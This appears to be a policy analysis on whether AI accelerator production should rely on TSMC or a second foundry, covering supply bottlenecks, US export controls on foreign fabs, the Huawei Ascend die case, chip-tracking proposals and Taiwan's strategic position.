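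Wafer capacity might be a smaller obstacle than it appears. The four American designers' accelerators used 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025, or 32,000 to 35,000 a month. Samsung plans to make about 50,000 a month at its Taylor fab, so on paper that plant could have supplied them all. Samsung's lower yields on large dies would reduce the output, and demand has grown a great deal since 2025, but governments and customers could give accelerators priority over phone and PC chips. Having an accelerator design ready for production is the harder problem.

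Designers could prepare a version of an accelerator for a second foundry in advance. The four companies spent about $52 billion on accelerator components in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). If each spent an illustrative $500 million to adapt one accelerator, the total would be $2 billion, or about 4 percent of that sum. The design would also need regular small production runs, because a foundry can't reach good yields on a chip it has never made. An accelerator company short of engineers may still prefer to assign them to its next product.

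### Bottlenecks that a second foundry would not remove

Accelerators need logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. From late 2024 to early 2025, that was TSMC's CoWoS packaging. As packaging capacity grew, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest limit, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic limited output less in both years. Even if Samsung or Intel had offered plenty of good logic dies in 2025, designers would still have lacked the memory to go with them.

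| Input | Main suppliers | Would a second foundry help? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Only if it also packages chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No |
| EUV machines | ASML | No; it would compete for them |

All three HBM makers have effectively sold their whole output. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines to equip them. Memory makers and foundries compete for some of the same ASML machines, so a new logic fab could delay a memory line.

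In a Taiwan crisis, a shortage of packaging capacity elsewhere could cancel out the benefit of a second foundry. Suppose that a fifth of accelerator dies were made outside Taiwan, but only a tenth of packaging capacity was outside Taiwan. If Taiwan's production stopped, no more than a tenth of normal output could continue, and half of the remaining dies could not be packaged. Intel's EMIB and the packaging plants TSMC plans in Arizona would ease this shortage. A TSMC order reported in October might also help. According to a headline linked from 张's article, TSMC gave GlobalFoundries a $2 billion contract for silicon interposers, the base layers used in CoWoS, and this is the first time that production of a key CoWoS component has moved to the United States.

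Some designs avoid most of these bottlenecks. The first Groq chip used a mature 14-nanometer process, and according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, one of its selling points was that it could be made and packaged entirely in the United States. But that chip is now badly dated, and its successors are designed for running models, so they couldn't replace the accelerators companies use for training.

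Shortages of parts other than leading-edge chips can also delay a data center. In July Wei said that power-management chips, which are made with much older processes, were in short supply because AI data centers need so many. TSMC was also short of testing machines.

### The case for one efficient supplier

A single supplier could make accelerators cheaper and better in normal times, because the industry would bear the large fixed cost of developing each node only once. Suppose development costs $10 billion and customers buy 5 million wafers over the node's life. A single supplier has to recover $2,000 per wafer. If two suppliers each develop their own version and split the market 80 to 20, the larger has to recover $2,500 per wafer and the smaller $10,000. The industry also spends an extra $10 billion that it could have put into capacity or the next node.

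Concentrating production also helps engineers learn faster, because all the wafers and designs pass through one company. Suppliers of design tools and circuit blocks have to support only one process, and chip designers save the cost of a second version of each chip.

TSMC's record in packaging supports this case. It has had little competition in CoWoS, yet its capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. High-bandwidth memory has three suppliers and is still sold out. At least one memory company also earns a higher gross margin than TSMC, so having several suppliers doesn't guarantee low prices when demand far exceeds capacity.

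However, competition has probably contributed to TSMC's efficiency. Without rivals, it could release new nodes more slowly or build fewer fabs, and customers would have no other process to compare with TSMC's. Lower costs at TSMC would help AI companies only if it passed on the savings.

Whether a second supplier is worth supporting depends on how likely disruption is and how badly people would need chips when it came. Suppose that supporting one reduces accelerator output by 2 percent every year. In the earlier example, a second supplier saves 8 percent of new supply in a year when Taiwan is lost, so it raises average output only if the chance of losing Taiwan is above 25 percent a year. If each accelerator were worth five times as much during a crisis, the threshold would fall to 5 percent. Moving TSMC's fabs abroad would save 27 percent of supply. If that also reduced output by 2 percent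 every year, the threshold would be about 7 percent, or 1.5 percent if accelerators were worth five times as much in a crisis. More TSMC fabs abroad would therefore protect better against the loss of Taiwan than a second supplier would. The main reason to support a second supplier is the risk that TSMC itself fails, overcharges or turns customers away.

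## What a single supplier would mean for governing AI through chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, and TSMC fabricates almost all of those made for customers outside China. A government with authority over TSMC's fabs can therefore influence who builds the most capable AI systems. The United States already uses this authority, mainly against China. A second supplier would probably weaken it only a little, because American export rules also apply to Samsung and Intel.

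### Why chips are easier to control than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for governing AI through computing power, or compute. They observe that general-purpose models improve predictably as developers use more compute, so a government that controls compute has some control over the most capable models.

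Compute is also easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people. Governments can find it because frontier training needs large data centers that use a lot of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the relevant size existed in 2023. Governments can also withhold compute, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are, and very few companies make them.

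Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources toward beneficial projects and enforce rules. They argue that regulating the use of finished models would not be enough, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and someone who stole a copy could run it almost anywhere.

This argument requires that there be few suppliers, but not that there be only one. The paper treats the 2020 foundry market at 10 nanometers and below as extremely concentrated, citing an estimate that TSMC had about 90 percent of it and Samsung had the rest. If Samsung won about 10 percent of outside 2-nanometer production by 2028, as the estimate given earlier suggests, the market would be about as concentrated as it was in 2020.

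*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments gain power from concentration in global networks. These networks tend to develop hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub and the domestic institutions to use that authority can collect information from the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut adversaries off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information by itself, but it lacked the institutions to make companies cut other countries off.

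The theory has critics, and Drezner (2020) introduced a book-length debate on it in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*. Farrell and Newman dispute an older view that networks have several hubs and become more balanced as competitors fill the gaps. Leading-edge manufacturing has so far become more concentrated, though China is trying to fill such a gap by supporting SMIC. TSMC resembles the financial case more than the internet one, because most of its fabs are outside the United States and Washington needs a partner's cooperation.

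### American rules that reach foreign fabs

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some chips made abroad. It covers a chip if the chip, the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant is the direct product of American technology or software. Leading-edge fabs all use American equipment, so the rule can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan or Samsung makes in South Korea.

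| Date | U.S. action | Effect on foundries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance limits on chips for China | Foundries need a license to ship chips above the limits |
| October 2023 | Wider limits and new warning signs | Foundries must investigate suspicious designs |
| January 2025 | Foundry due-diligence rule | Foundries must presume that advanced chips are restricted |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Uncertainty about part of the due-diligence rule |
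| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China | Exporters must certify that the sales take no foundry capacity from American users |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access and on Chinese chip designers | Most Chinese designers need a license for advanced chips |

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed what a foundry has to prove. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that foundries had trouble checking. A contract might forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file. A customer could also order modest dies and have another company combine them into a powerful package.

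The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, therefore based the rule on facts that manufacturers can check: the node and the number of transistors. A foundry has to presume that any logic chip made at roughly 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip. The original rule allowed three ways around this presumption:

- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla.
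- The designer is based in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to the bureau.
- The foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*.

Foundries report each quarter on designers in the second group, listing product names and quantities. They must also look for warning signs, such as a customer who overpays or names a freight company as the final destination. The reports let Washington monitor chip orders and the licenses let it block them, powers that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects.

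Designers outside the approved list were supposed to apply by April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants keep their temporary status for only 180 days.

For much of 2025 and 2026, foundries had reason to doubt whether the whole rule still applied. The rule's worldwide license requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), asked the Commerce Department to confirm that foundries still had to comply. He wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule all along.

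In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on November 20, one day after the rule took effect, that TSMC had halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a license. Until then, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process, according to a person with direct knowledge of the matter. Chinese designers can generally still use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

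The United States has both tightened and loosened controls on Chinese customers. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Exporters must certify that making these chips for China will not divert global foundry capacity from American users of similar or better chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The scarcer TSMC's wafers are, the harder it is to certify this, so a second foundry with spare capacity could make sales to China easier to approve.

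### The dies that reached Huawei

The United States had barred Huawei from ordering advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a compute die made by TSMC. TSMC had been supplying matching dies to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, TSMC stopped those shipments, while Sophgo denied any direct business relationship with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to support its denial.

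Estimates of the number of dies differ. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* cites an estimate of nearly 3 million by Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND and a main contributor to the 2024 paper on compute. Moolenaar's letter values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

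These figures are roughly consistent. If a 7-nanometer wafer cost an illustrative $10,000, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. At about 65 large dies per wafer, that would be 3.25 million dies before losses to defects. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C still contained such dies a year later, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

The official response included the January 2025 due-diligence rule and trade restrictions on 16 companies, including Sophgo. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle an American investigation (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, or about $1 billion if the wafers were worth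 $500 million. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei worth $1.1 billion. At the same ratio, TSMC would pay about $136 million for $500 million of wafers. Sixteen months after the Reuters report, Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential in his letter.

The case weakens the idea that a single foundry makes controls easy to enforce. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910, and the die that Sophgo ordered closely resembled it. TSMC may therefore have been the only foundry with records of both designs, but an outside company made the discovery from a finished product. A foundry knows who placed an order and how many wafers it shipped, but not who will use the dies unless someone tracks them afterward.

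### Registering and locating chips

One idea in the 2024 paper is an international register of AI chips. A single foundry would make one easier to start, because one company's production records would cover nearly all new compute dies. But wafer counts alone would not be accurate enough. On an order of 50,000 wafers with 65 dies each, a two-point difference in yield, such as 70 percent instead of 72, changes the number of working dies by 65,000. A designer could hide that many by overstating its losses, so inspectors would also need test results for individual dies.

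No such international register exists. The United States has come closer to requiring location checks through the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to finish the text in December.

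The bill would let the government choose among on-site inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. A trusted server could estimate a chip's location by timing its reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometers from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

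The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move chips if they knew the schedule. Random inspections would solve this problem whether one foundry made the chips or several did. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticizes the bill's deadline of up to one year for requiring security mechanisms on exported chips.

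### Would a single supplier make controls stronger?

A single supplier offers governments some advantages. Officials have one set of records to inspect and one company to persuade, and a customer that TSMC refuses has no other foundry to try. If each foundry independently has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a disguised Chinese order, a buyer who tries every foundry succeeds 20 percent of the time when there is one, 36 percent when there are two and 49 percent when there are three.

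The advantage shrinks if all the foundries use the same government list, because an unlisted customer would then fail the check at every foundry. American policy has moved in this direction since January 2025. A government list also reduces the risk of relying on one company's judgment, as in the Sophgo case, where one company's mistake let through at least 2 million dies.

Events in November 2026 also suggest that Washington would lose little control by having a second supplier. The Straits Times cites a Financial Times report that Samsung, like TSMC, suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the new rule. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes concern in South Korea that the rule would hurt Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging companies. Intel, an American company partly owned by the US government, is even easier for Washington to control.

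Still, competitors may be less careful about whom they serve. TSMC has more orders than it can fill, so it loses almost nothing by turning away a questionable customer. A challenger with a half-empty fab loses money on every wafer it doesn't sell, so it has a stronger reason to believe what the customer says. Regulators would need to inspect such a company more often.

A sole supplier can also resist the government that regulates it. The United States can fine TSMC, but it could not cut the company off without losing most of its own supply of accelerators. A $1 billion fine would equal only about two days of TSMC's revenue. The long wait for a penalty in the Sophgo case might reflect this bargaining power, though complicated investigations often take years. The United States could more credibly make a serious threat against TSMC if American companies could buy accelerators from another foundry.

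Export controls also give China a reason to build its own suppliers, a risk that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The November rule sends more Chinese designers to SMIC, which already can't meet demand for its 7-nanometer-class chips. Chinese companies will probably get fewer accelerators in the short run, but SMIC gains customers, money and experience in the long run. A second foundry outside China would not change this much if the same rules kept Chinese companies away from both.

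The number of governments that have to cooperate matters more than the number of foundries. With TSMC, Samsung and Intel as suppliers, Washington has to work with Taiwan and South Korea. A large Chinese leading-edge foundry would weaken American control far more than a strong Samsung would.

### Whose leverage is it?

The US government has the most power over how TSMC treats its customers, because it has legal reach and an agency that can use it, the two conditions that Farrell and Newman describe. How quickly TSMC stopped Chinese orders in November is good evidence of this. TSMC also earns most of its revenue from North America, so it has a commercial reason to comply.

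Taiwan's government controls the territory where TSMC makes its newest chips and decides which technology the company may take abroad. It can also restrict exports directly. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that need special permission to receive sensitive goods. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. It would find it much harder to use chip exports as leverage against the United States, which Taiwan needs for its defense.

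TSMC's own leverage comes mostly from choosing where to invest and whose orders to fill. It can ask for tariff exemptions in return for building fabs in the United States, as Taiwanese companies did in the January 2026 trade agreement. But it can't easily defy an American export rule, because its fabs depend on American tools.

Beijing can put pressure on the United States through other industries. China's control of rare-earth minerals, which many manufacturers need, was important in the bargaining that led to a trade truce. Under the truce, the United States has suspended a rule that would extend export restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by restricted firms. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. But this leverage has limits, since the department announced its November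 controls on foundries and data centers only about ten days after that report.

Washington also disputes Beijing's account of what counts as a new restriction. On May 31, 2026, the United States issued guidance that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses for advanced AI chips. China criticized the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

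### Do chip fabs protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan think TSMC's importance helps protect the island from a Chinese attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularized this idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, made a similar argument in 2021. According to this view, the United States would have to defend Taiwan to protect its chip supply, and China would hesitate to destroy an industry its economy depends on.

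China would probably gain little by seizing TSMC's fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy the fabs if China attacked.

Export controls weaken part of this argument. The fewer advanced chips Chinese companies can buy from TSMC, the less China loses if the fabs stop, while losing Taiwan's output would hurt American AI companies badly. A Chinese government that cared mainly about the AI race could even see an advantage in stopping production for everyone. It would still have to weigh that advantage against the other harms of war, including sanctions, lost trade and possible defeat.

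It is also uncertain how much Taiwan's chips affect American support for the island. The United States passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC existed, so chips can't be its only reason to support Taiwan. The prospect of losing access to them would give it more reason to join a war, though the fighting could destroy the fabs. Taiwan's dominance in chips probably makes other countries care more about its security, but it doesn't guarantee that they would fight for it.

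### What American fabs would change

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged Taiwan to split production of chips for the American market evenly with the United States, arguing that the United States could not easily protect Taiwan while depending on it so heavily. Taiwan's government rejected the proposal. Supporters of the silicon-shield idea worry that each new American fab makes Taiwan less important to Washington.

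Fabs in Arizona would give the United States more direct control than the foreign direct product rule does. Officials could inspect them under American law, and in an emergency the government could make them serve certain customers first. Taiwan could no longer stop these fabs' chips at its own border.

The shift will be small at first as a share of TSMC's output. If the first two Arizona fabs each made 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, they would provide about 11 percent of the leading-edge capacity estimated earlier. But those 60,000 wafers a month would be well above what the four big American designers used for accelerators in 2025, though their needs have since grown. Many of the finished dies would still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

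Taiwan will keep considerable leverage as long as TSMC develops each new process there and follows the rule that its overseas fabs use older processes than its fabs in Taiwan. Samsung's fab in Texas and Intel's in Arizona, however, would increase Washington's control without requiring Taiwan's permission, which gives American officials another reason to want a second supplier.

### What foundry controls can't reach

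Foundry controls apply only to chips that have not yet been made, so they do not affect accelerators already running in data centers. Stopping smugglers who buy finished accelerators requires customs checks, inspections or location signals instead.

A Chinese developer can also use chips without owning them by renting computing power from a data center in another country, where the chips may have arrived legally. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security also applies the requirement to chips that are already abroad if their use changes. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online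 shops.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a tenth of common estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

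Data centers that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting its computing power across sites. A Chinese company could still rent a smaller amount of computing power from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way but could easily run many copies of a finished one.

Foundry controls cannot stop software from improving. Suppose better software halves the computing power needed for a given result every year. After three years, a company with 10,000 chips and no new supply could do what would have taken 80,000 chips at the start. A competitor that began with the same number of chips, used the same software and increased its number of chips 2.5-fold a year would by then have nearly 16 times as much computing power. Controls can therefore keep one developer behind another without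 keeping either below a fixed level of capability. They are even less useful against specialized models that are dangerous but need little computing power, a limit that Sastry and colleagues recognize.
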